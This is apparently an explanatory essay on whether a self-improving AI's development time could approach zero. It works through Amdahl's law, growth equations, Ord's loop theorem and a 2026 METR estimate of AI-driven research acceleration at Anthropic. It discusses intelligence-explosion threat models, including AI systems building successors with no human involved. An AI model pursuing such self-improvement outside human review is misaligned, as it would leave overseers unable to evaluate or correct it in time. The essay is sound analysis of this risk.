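# Can the time a self-improving AI needs to develop a new capability approach zero, and which bottlenecks would remain?

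## What it would mean for development time to approach zero

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The argument that this process could run away goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people could, the better machine could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

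Good wrote in his abstract that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, though he declined to guess on what principles. The premises of his argument for an intelligence explosion don't imply that this would happen quickly. They would all hold even if each better machine took ten years to build. A fast explosion requires the further premise that better designers are also faster, so that each machine takes less time to develop than the last. Taken to its limit, that premise leads to the claim that a new capability would take no time to develop.

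People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some writers apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, while others reserve it for strong feedback. Ball (2026), in *Iron Makes Iron*, calls recursion weak when a technology is a key input into better versions of itself, as iron tools were for making iron, and strong when a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for the whole range, from humans doing nearly all of the work to humans doing none, and includes cases where the gains fizzle out. The broad usage suits a question about development time because the human share of the work helps set the pace.

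### The steps of one development cycle

Development time is the time from starting work on a capability that an AI system lacks to having a system that demonstrably has it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, is a favourite example of fast improvement. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that the program played itself millions of times and within days could beat the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. Those days cover only the training run. Development time also includes the work of figuring out how to build such a program, which people had started long before.

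A cycle begins when a person or an AI system chooses an idea worth trying and writes the code for it. Experiments, usually on small models, then test whether the change helps. Next, the developer needs data, which may be text, recordings, or practice tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Training follows, with a long first stage on a large body of data (pre-training) and later stages that shape the model's skills and behaviour (post-training). The developer then tests whether the model has the capability (evaluation). Some capabilities also need new hardware, from more of the same chips to a kind of chip that no factory yet makes.

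Real projects go back and forth between these steps. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, describes ordinary AI research as a loop: take a system that performs well, scale up some aspect of it, see what breaks, find the engineering fix, and scale it again. The steps also take very different amounts of time. Ord gives decades for designing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips, months for designing better pre-training, and seconds for designing a better scaffold, the software around a model that provides tools and organises its work. He expects further self-improvement to shorten any of these times by a substantial factor, but he also expects each step to have a floor, a minimum time it takes however capable the system is.

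### Three readings of "approaches zero"

Taken literally, the claim is that development times would fall below any duration, even a microsecond. Hardly anybody defends this. In some mathematical models of self-improvement, a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. Modellers typically expect the model to stop being accurate before that date.

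A weaker reading is that development time becomes negligible compared with human timescales, falling from months to hours. The popular picture of the intelligence explosion fits this reading. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, traces that picture to the science fiction of Vernor Vinge, in which an AI that crosses a certain threshold becomes godlike "nearly instantaneously". The difference between a few hours and zero is enormous for a physicist or a chip designer, but it makes no practical difference to a safety team or a regulator, because no committee can study a system and reach a decision in a few hours.

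The weakest reading is that development takes much less time than it does now. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects AI systems that are good at AI research to fit as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so this would be about a sixfold speedup. Development times would still be measured in weeks or months.

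Forecasts of fast self-improvement often don't specify which of these they mean. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance at 60% or more that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. This forecast is about who does the work, so a fully automated cycle could still take half a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that an explosion is imminent, chiefly because each gain in AI capability should speed up further progress less than the one before. Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, sees ample evidence of weak recursion but almost none of strong recursion.

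### Drawing out a skill and creating one

A model can have a skill that it doesn't normally show. A better prompt, a few worked examples or a new scaffold may bring out the skill within minutes, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). If this counts as developing a capability, development time is already close to zero in some cases, but that leaves open the harder case of a skill that the existing weights would not produce under any prompt or scaffold. To create such a skill, the developer has to change the weights, which requires data and training.

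Ord doubts very short loops because of this difference. An agent could redesign its own scaffold repeatedly, taking seconds per round, and might well gain something. But he thinks the gains would be very unlikely to take off while the model inside the scaffold stayed fixed.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind much recent progress in mathematics and coding, is hard to classify as either developing new capabilities or drawing out existing ones. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) explains that the model produces text in search of an answer that a program can check, and training then makes the successful kind of text more likely. By this description, the method could take a skill that appears once in a thousand attempts and make it reliable, but it could not reinforce a skill that never appears.

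The line between drawing out a capability that a model already has and creating a new one is probably blurred. Once a model handles easier tasks reliably, it may start to solve harder ones occasionally, and enough rounds of this could produce a skill that the original model had no trace of. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. But one side wins every game of Go, so self-play always provides some success to learn from, even when both players are terrible. Attempts to prove a hard theorem may all fail, which would leave no success to learn from. How long development should take still depends greatly on where a capability falls between the two.

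### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one project takes from start to finish, and throughput is the number of projects that finish in a given period. People easily confuse the two when making claims about fast AI progress.

Suppose a developer runs 300 projects in parallel, each of which takes 30 days, with start dates spread evenly over the month. Ten projects finish every day, or one every 2.4 hours. Each capability still takes 30 days to develop, though the frequent completions could make development time look close to zero from outside. A customer who needs a new capability today must wait 30 days for it unless the developer foresaw the need and started a month ago.

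Parallel work can shorten latency only when the projects are independent attempts at the same goal. If finding a method that works takes ten attempts of three days each, one team needs 30 days and ten teams need three. Adding teams doesn't help when each attempt depends on the result of the previous one. If twelve capabilities take 30 days each and each requires the one before, developing all twelve takes 360 days, however many other projects run alongside.

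Recursive self-improvement is a chain of this sort, because a system must exist before it can start designing its successor. The time for one trip around the loop, the generation time, is therefore a latency. The conditions under which growth could become infinite at a finite date depend on the generation time.

Patel forecasts gains in both latency and throughput. In a passage that Smith quotes, he estimates that today's AI systems work at about ten times human speed, and that an automated researcher, working nights and weekends too, would do roughly 50 times as much per calendar week as a human one. For thinking and programming, this is a gain in latency, because a year of one person's work would take about a week. He also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments (practice tasks for reinforcement learning) than exist now. This is a gain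 in throughput, and it would not necessarily shorten the time needed to build one environment or to train a model on it.

### Amdahl's law and a cycle of 100 days

If only some steps of the development cycle become faster, the remaining steps limit how much faster the whole cycle can run. Computer designers met this problem in the 1960s, when they considered splitting a job among many processors. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, pointed out that about 40% of the instructions in typical workloads went on managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. A specialised machine might halve the figure to 20%. Even if everything else then took no time, the job would run only five times faster. Amdahl's own estimate of the limit was five to seven times.

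His paper contains no equations, but the rule that bears his name is a short one. Let *p* be the share of the original time that goes to the steps that become faster, and let *s* be the factor by which they speed up. The untouched steps still take a share 1 − *p* of the original time, and the faster steps now take *p*/*s*. The speed-up of the whole is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

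As *s* grows without limit, *p*/*s* approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*). According to the textbook Dive into Systems, if 99% of a program can be split among processors, even a million of them cannot make it run more than 100 times faster.

The same arithmetic applies to developing a capability. An invented cycle of 100 days might include 30 days for ideas and code, 25 for experiments, 30 for training and 15 for evaluation, assuming that the data and chips are already at hand. If an AI system produces ideas and code 1,000 times faster, *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 1,000. The 30 days shrink to about 43 minutes, but the whole cycle still takes about 70 days.

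| What becomes faster (illustrative) | Ideas and code | Experiments | Training | Evaluation | Whole cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 days | 25 days | 30 days | 15 days | 100 days | 1 |
| Ideas and code, 10 times | 3 | 25 | 30 | 15 | 73 | 1.37 |
| Ideas and code, 1,000 times | 0.03 | 25 | 30 | 15 | 70.03 | 1.43 |
| Everything except training, 1,000 times | 0.03 | 0.025 | 30 | 0.015 | 30.07 | 3.33 |
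| Every step, 10 times | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 10 | 10 |

Speeding up ideas and code by 1,000 times instead of 10 saves only three more days. A tenfold speedup of every step shortens the cycle far more than a thousandfold speedup of every step except training. For the cycle to fit into a single day, the training run alone would have to become more than 30 times shorter.

Something like this already happens inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites Amdahl's law and reports that, as AI systems helped the company's staff produce more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

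Amdahl's law rests on assumptions that a development cycle only partly meets. One is that the size of the job is fixed. Gustafson, a computer scientist who worked on massively parallel machines, objected that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, so speed-up should be measured on problems that grow with the machine. A laboratory with very fast automated programmers may likewise run many more projects without finishing any of them much sooner. Gustafson's objection holds for throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, but Amdahl's law still limits latency, the time a single project takes.

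The calculation also assumes that the steps happen one after another and that a more capable system produces ideas faster but not better ones. The second assumption matters more here. Such a system might choose experiments well enough to need only a fifth as many, or find a training method that reaches the same result with less computation. If better choices cut the experiments in the invented cycle from 25 days to five, the total would fall from 70 days to 50, even though each experiment would take as long as before. Training and evaluation would then account for 45 of those days.

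## When shrinking development times can add up to a limit

An endless series of steps can finish by a fixed date if the steps shrink fast enough. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff applied this idea to computing in 1985. In the simple version that Ord retells, AI systems do all the work behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing speed. The first doubling takes two years. Because the AI systems run on computers, they then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. After *n* doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. The total approaches four years without reaching it, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years.

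Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave a fuller model in which people and machines both do computer science. A fixed yearly budget pays for the machines, and the price of computing falls faster as the combined community grows. The price halves every four years with the human community alone, and every two years once machines do as much work as the humans. As the price falls, the same budget buys more machines. If the budget could buy, in one year at starting prices, machines equal to the whole human community, the combined community would become infinite in size after 4.62 years. With a budget one hundredth as large, this would still take only 21.51 years.

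Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down as the date approached. He least trusted the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because past declines had depended on radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within about 11 years.

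### The standard growth equation

The steps don't have to halve. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, the total is still finite, though the end comes later. Most models of recursive self-improvement express this with one equation:

*dA*/*dt* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is a measure of AI capability, *dA*/*dt* is the speed at which it rises, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *r* sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. When *r* is 0, there is no feedback and *A* rises at a constant speed. When *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed, so every doubling takes the same amount of time and growth is exponential.

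When *r* is above 1, doubling *A* more than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the last. For *r* = 2 that factor is a half, which gives the series of two years, one year, six months and so on. The curve of *A* against time then has a vertical asymptote at year four, so *A* passes every finite level before that date. Ord calls this singular growth. If the first doubling again takes two years, an *r* of 1.1 puts the asymptote at about year 30 and an *r* of 1.01 at about year 290. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised to find that an exponent of 2 was enough for a singularity. He then showed, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), that lowering the exponent towards 1 delays the singularity more and more but removes it only at exactly 1.

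To see where *r* might come from, recent work starts with a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

*dA*/*dt* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* (delta) is their productivity. The exponent *λ* (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating work and having to coordinate. Doubling their number multiplies progress by 2^*λ*, which is usually less than two. The exponent *β* (beta) is above 0 and accounts for ideas getting harder to find as *A* rises. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

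This changes when AI systems supply the research labour. Let *A* now be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If *C* is the amount of computing power, then *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

*dA*/*dt* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

With the stock of chips fixed, this is the standard equation with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is singular if *λ* exceeds *β*, that is, if the extra labour from better software outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next idea. With invented values of 0.7 for *λ* and 0.5 for *β*, each doubling of *A* multiplies the effect of labour by 1.62 and makes further proportional progress 1.41 times harder, so the next doubling takes 87% as long. If *β* were 0.9 instead, each doubling would take 15% longer than the one before. Whether growth is singular therefore depends on fairly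 small differences between two numbers that are hard to measure.

A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the same contest between faster research and rising difficulty. One AI system writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two systems. If the next doubling needs three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half, each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. If the second doubling instead needs six papers and the third needs 18, the first three doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last,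 every doubling takes two months.

Forethought also uses *r*, but defines it as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The explosive case above has an *r* of about 1.7 by that definition and about 1.4 in the standard equation. The dividing line is 1 under both definitions.

Ord points out that if *A* is efficiency, models of this kind describe only a growing supply of AI labour, with no improvement in its quality. He calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

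### Faster than exponential, with no asymptote

In the standard equation, all growth faster than exponential is singular, meaning it reaches infinity in finite time. In other equations, growth can be faster than exponential without being singular. Suppose the speed of progress is some function *f*(*A*). A small gain in *A* then takes a time equal to the size of the gain divided by *f*(*A*), and adding up these times over all levels of *A* gives the time needed to reach infinity. Growth has a vertical asymptote only if this sum is finite.

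Moravec (1999) looked for the boundary before Ord did, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He first assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor. If computers also produce all the new knowledge, their speed reaches infinity at a finite date. He soon decided that this assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. The singularity still occurred under the weaker assumption that the world's computing power grows as the square of knowledge, but growth was only exponential when computing power was proportional to knowledge.

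Four years later Moravec found a case in between. If *A* grows at the speed *A*(1 + log *A*), the result is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. This eventually overtakes any ordinary exponential, but *A* is finite at every date. When he squared the factor containing the logarithm, *A* again became infinite at a finite date.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the person most associated with the technological singularity, preferred the version without an asymptote. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, and believed that double exponential growth was already visible in the long historical record. In an excerpt from his 2005 book at The Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil likewise writes that growth rates would stay finite in strict mathematical terms but become so extreme that the changes would seem to "rupture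 the fabric of human history".

Kurzweil's equation could arise if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the others make discoveries. With *A* researchers, the contribution of each might grow with the logarithm of *A*, so total progress would be proportional to *A* log *A*. Ord finds this plausible but fragile, because even a small increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would push growth out of this narrow range.

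Kurzweil's objection to infinite knowledge is a good reason to doubt that any singular curve holds all the way to its asymptote, but a weaker reason to reject the curve as a description of the years before. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) discusses economists who ruled out every exponent above 1 because they considered infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg objects that a highly simplified model doesn't have to hold forever, and that factors it leaves out can stop a process it has described well until then.

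Human population growth is a real example. Ord recounts that the economist Michael Kremer found that, over a million years, the growth rate was roughly proportional to population size. That corresponds to an *r* of 2, so the fitted curve has a vertical asymptote. Sandberg notes that population growth departed from this kind of curve in the 1970s, so the asymptote was not a forecast, even though the model had been useful for an extremely long time.

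### Counting trips around the loop

Ord questions an assumption behind all of these equations, that a gain in capability starts to speed up research the instant it arrives. In practice, a better training method doesn't speed up the next round of research until somebody has trained a model with it.

Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone that is too close to its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe the howl well enough. Many loops in AI development take months or years, which is long enough for the steps to matter.

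If *A* grows continuously according to *dA*/*dt* = *A*², starting at *A* = 1 with time in months, it reaches infinity after one month. If the feedback instead arrives only once a month, each trip around the loop adds *A*² at the end, and *A* after successive months is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is faster than any exponential, but *A* is never infinite. However fast the gains grow, only finitely many loops have finished by any given date, and each has added a finite amount.

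An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many loops in a finite time. Ord's model allows for this by letting each loop have its own length. *Tₙ* is the generation time of the *n*th loop, and Δ*Aₙ* is the amount by which that loop raises capability. His theorem is that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- the sum of all the generation times *Tₙ* is finite;
- the sum of all the gains Δ*Aₙ* is infinite.

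The proof is short. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many loops can finish before any given date, so *A* is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite amount, *A* has a ceiling no matter how many loops finish. If the times add up to a finite amount and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many loops finish before some date and raise *A* past every level.

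Larger gains per loop can't produce a singularity if the loops shorten too slowly. Suppose the first loop takes a year and the *n*th loop takes 1/*n* years. Loop times approach zero, and the millionth loop takes only about half a minute. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... years, grows without limit, so *A* never becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord adds that this would be true even if each loop multiplied *A* by 2^*A*.

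If the *n*th loop instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, all the loops together take a finite time, about 100.6 years. Even if each loop adds only 1/*n* to *A*, growth is singular, because these shrinking gains add up to infinity. The two processes remain similar for a very long time. After a million loops, the first has run for 14.4 years and the second for 13.5, and capability in the second has risen by only about 14 units.

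In the first example, development time approaches zero, but there is no final date. A final date requires development time to approach zero quickly enough. The same distinction applies to Forethought's argument about training runs. Eth and Davidson write that, as long as each run can be somewhat faster than the last, training runs "could eventually approach zero duration". But runs that keep getting shorter may level off at three weeks, and even if their duration does approach zero, it may do so as slowly as 1/*n*. Ord notes that Eth and Davidson don't claim the improvements could go on for ever, and he expects the time needed to train a new generation to stop falling well above zero.

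A shrinking doubling time isn't enough either. If every loop takes six months, and the first multiplies capability by 2, the second by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256, the doubling time falls from six months to three, then to one and a half, then to about three weeks, and keeps halving. Only 20 loops fit into a decade, so capability at the end of it is enormous but finite, even though a chart of the doubling times looks just like Solomonoff's series. Solomonoff's doublings lead to an asymptote because each is a separate loop, so generation time and doubling time shrink together.

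### A floor of one month

Suppose Solomonoff's series runs as before, except that no doubling can take less than one month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it now takes a month, as does every doubling after it.

| Months since the start | Doublings with no floor | Doublings with a one-month floor | Capability with the floor |
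|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 2 times the start |
| 36 | 2 | 2 | 4 times |
| 42 | 3 | 3 | 8 times |
| 45 | 4 | 4 | 16 times |
| 46.5 | 5 | 5 | 32 times |
| 48 | Infinitely many | 6 | 64 times |
| 58.5 | – | 17 | 131,072 times |

The one-month floor has no effect for almost four years, but then it prevents growth from becoming infinite at a finite time. From then on, the technology doubles every month, a 4,096-fold increase each year, compared with about 41% a year at the start. Even without a mathematical singularity, people would struggle to keep up with growth that fast.

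The growth rate depends heavily on the length of the floor. With a floor of six months, capability would double only twice a year, a fourfold increase. With a floor of one day, it would double 365 times a year, increasing by a factor of about 10^110. No physical quantity such as computing power could grow that fast, so some other limit would slow growth within weeks.

Ord expects every loop to have a minimum duration, but this is a judgement about technology that his theorem doesn't prove. He thinks that very quick loops, such as redesigning a scaffold, can't bypass the slower ones, because they change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. He doesn't give a figure for the minimum, which would depend mainly on how short training runs can become.

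Once generation times reach a floor, capability grows linearly if each loop adds the same amount, or exponentially if each loop multiplies it by the same factor, as in the table. Ord finds the exponential pattern quite plausible and uses it to sketch the phases of an intelligence explosion. At first, people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a rate they set. As AI systems take over, generation times fall and the growth rate rises, making growth faster than exponential. When generation times reach their floor, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate set by machine speed. Finally, capability levels off.

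Capability levels off in the last phase because it reaches a ceiling, which is a different limit from a minimum development time. Discussions of self-improvement often assume that this ceiling is perfect reasoning. Ord lists several ceilings that a system could reach sooner, including the limits of silicon chips or neural networks and a lack of training data for certain skills. Even a system with perfect reasoning would still have to run experiments to learn about the world.

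Ord stresses that none of this makes self-improvement slow or safe. If AI systems made progress ten times faster without changing the shape of its curve, a decade of advances would still arrive every year.

### Overlapping improvements

An AI company improves its systems through hundreds of overlapping projects rather than in separate generations. One project may deliver a better data filter on Monday and another faster training code on Tuesday. Capability then rises almost smoothly, so the continuous equations and their asymptotes might seem to apply again.

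Smooth progress can still have a delay in it. Ord considers a version of the equation in which the speed of progress today depends on the capability that existed some fixed time ago, say 30 days. During the first 30 days, the speed depends only on capabilities from before the start, all of them finite, so *A* is finite on day 30. The same reasoning applies to each later 30-day period. *A* can therefore grow faster than exponentially, but it stays finite at every finite time. A singularity would require the delay itself to shrink towards zero quickly enough, which is much the same condition as before. The 300 staggered projects in the earlier example have a delay of this kind, however smoothly their results arrive.

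Part of the gain from a better AI can feed back into development within a day, while the rest comes only when the next model is ready. For example, a project that began three weeks ago can start using today's better coding assistant tomorrow. If all the delays are longer than some positive minimum, the argument above still works with that minimum in place of the 30 days. If they range all the way down to zero, the argument fails, and a smooth model can again have a vertical asymptote.

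Overlap would therefore justify the continuous models only if some improvements fed back almost at once and never ran out. Ord's answer is that the quick loops change too little of the system. This is convincing for scaffolds, but less certain for a system that could usefully adjust its own weights within minutes, since that loop would be quick and could also change much of the system. Even then, every computation takes some time, so development time would have a minimum and literal infinity would be out of reach. But a minimum of a few minutes would be negligible by human standards.

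The continuous equations also remain good approximations while a doubling takes much longer than a loop. In the earlier example with *r* = 1.2, if the first doubling takes a year, the equation puts the asymptote at about 7.7 years. If the shortest possible loop is one month, and a loop at best doubles capability, the growth the equation predicts becomes impossible only after some 18 doublings, about 7.1 years in. By then capability has risen roughly 260,000-fold. The equation could therefore describe nearly everything before that point accurately, even though it wrongly predicts infinite capability.

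### Measures that can reach infinity harmlessly

Capability, which we have called *A*, has no single natural scale, and the shape of its growth curve can depend on the scale used. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo points. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds that one player beats another, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. Whether growth is faster than exponential can therefore depend on whether the scale is logarithmic.

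Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If a quantity rises without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord's two conditions give the same result on either scale.

Whether a capability appears to become infinite in a finite time can depend on how it is measured, if one scale has a maximum and the other doesn't. Suppose a system completes 90% of one kind of task, and its success rate rises by one percentage point a month. After ten months it completes all of them. On another scale, the average number of tasks per failure, the same system starts at 10, reaches 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite in the tenth month. This second curve is a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

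Physicists would call this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from how something is measured. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Ord thinks it behaves somewhat like the number of tasks per failure. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability, at any length, on the kinds of computer task in METR's collection. The system might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity. Ord also doubts that gains on such a measure would shorten generation times, since it tracks how long a system can work without failing rather than how fast it works.

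Even with unlimited computing power, today's training methods might also not produce skill in areas where no program can score the results. Software efficiency could therefore rise explosively to its limit and still leave a system worse than people at some kinds of work.

These difficulties limit what anyone could conclude from data during an explosion. Suppose capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the standard equation, growth that keeps accelerating this way must reach an asymptote, but if the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, there is no asymptote. Whether there is one depends on the whole future course of growth, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude it unless we already know the form of the equation. Ord would still count a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He would also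 want to know how quickly generation times are falling and how much further they could fall, and he suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report theirs, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

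## How fast AI development runs now and whether it feeds on itself

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures on past training efficiency gains, headcount and computing power, but turned down a few requests.

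### Twice the earlier pace

Most of the evidence that outsiders can inspect comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

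Much of the case for acceleration depends on three internal models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. The internal models also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

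Ord still thinks a version of the single-jump explanation is possible. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Ord argues Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Adjusted for that gain, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

METR used a different method and got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the recent rise is catching up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis, although Rodriguez says almost every version came out near two.

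The rest of the case is hard to judge from outside. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may well be true, but it means readers can check only the weaker part of the argument.

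The index also covers only well-specified tasks, whose answers a program or a marking scheme can grade. Faster progress on these doesn't guarantee faster progress on open-ended work. METR lists this as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has at times lagged behind what models achieve in real use. All of the internal evidence comes from one company, so it can't show how fast other companies are moving.

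Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress, and an estimate with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves open whether that threshold has been crossed. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Rodriguez writes that METR got 1.97 when it worked through the private numbers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

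Anthropic has since changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met the threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company wrote in its documentation for Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but the filing is partly a forecast, so it adds little independent support to METR's measurement.

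### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase in the pace of progress. If Anthropic now progresses at 1.9 times its old speed, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. On this estimate, AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing throughout the period, so the result doesn't show how fast progress would be with a fixed stock of chips, which is the situation in models of a software intelligence explosion.

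Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration. METR thinks such causes probably played a large part in late 2025 but doesn't think they explain why the faster pace has lasted. The timing is also consistent with AI contributing to the acceleration, because scores began to climb faster in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But this timing is modest evidence, and most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure is redacted.

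Staff estimates of their own speedup are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the best internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, the estimate with Mythos 5 was about six times. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

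Under Amdahl's law, a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be real. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and didn't speed up the other 45%, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. The staff may also have compared their current work with doing the same job entirely by hand, including tasks that nobody would have bothered with before AI because they took too much effort.

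Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this increase that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. He assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Eight times as much code can produce a much smaller gain in research. Suppose that coding always takes the same share of a researcher's time, however fast it becomes, and that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. In the usual economic model of this, output is multiplied by 8 to the power of that share. Output doubles if coding takes a third of the time and grows to 2.8 times its original level if coding takes half. The true gain is smaller if the extra code is longer than necessary or serves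 projects of little value. METR's *Notes* record its finding from earlier in the year that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in a standard benchmark.

### How much research Claude leads

In September, Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its AI research and development. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still supervised this work, as Rodriguez also stresses, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. A model might well misjudge this, since it would have to distinguish projects it led from those in which a person made the few decisions that mattered.

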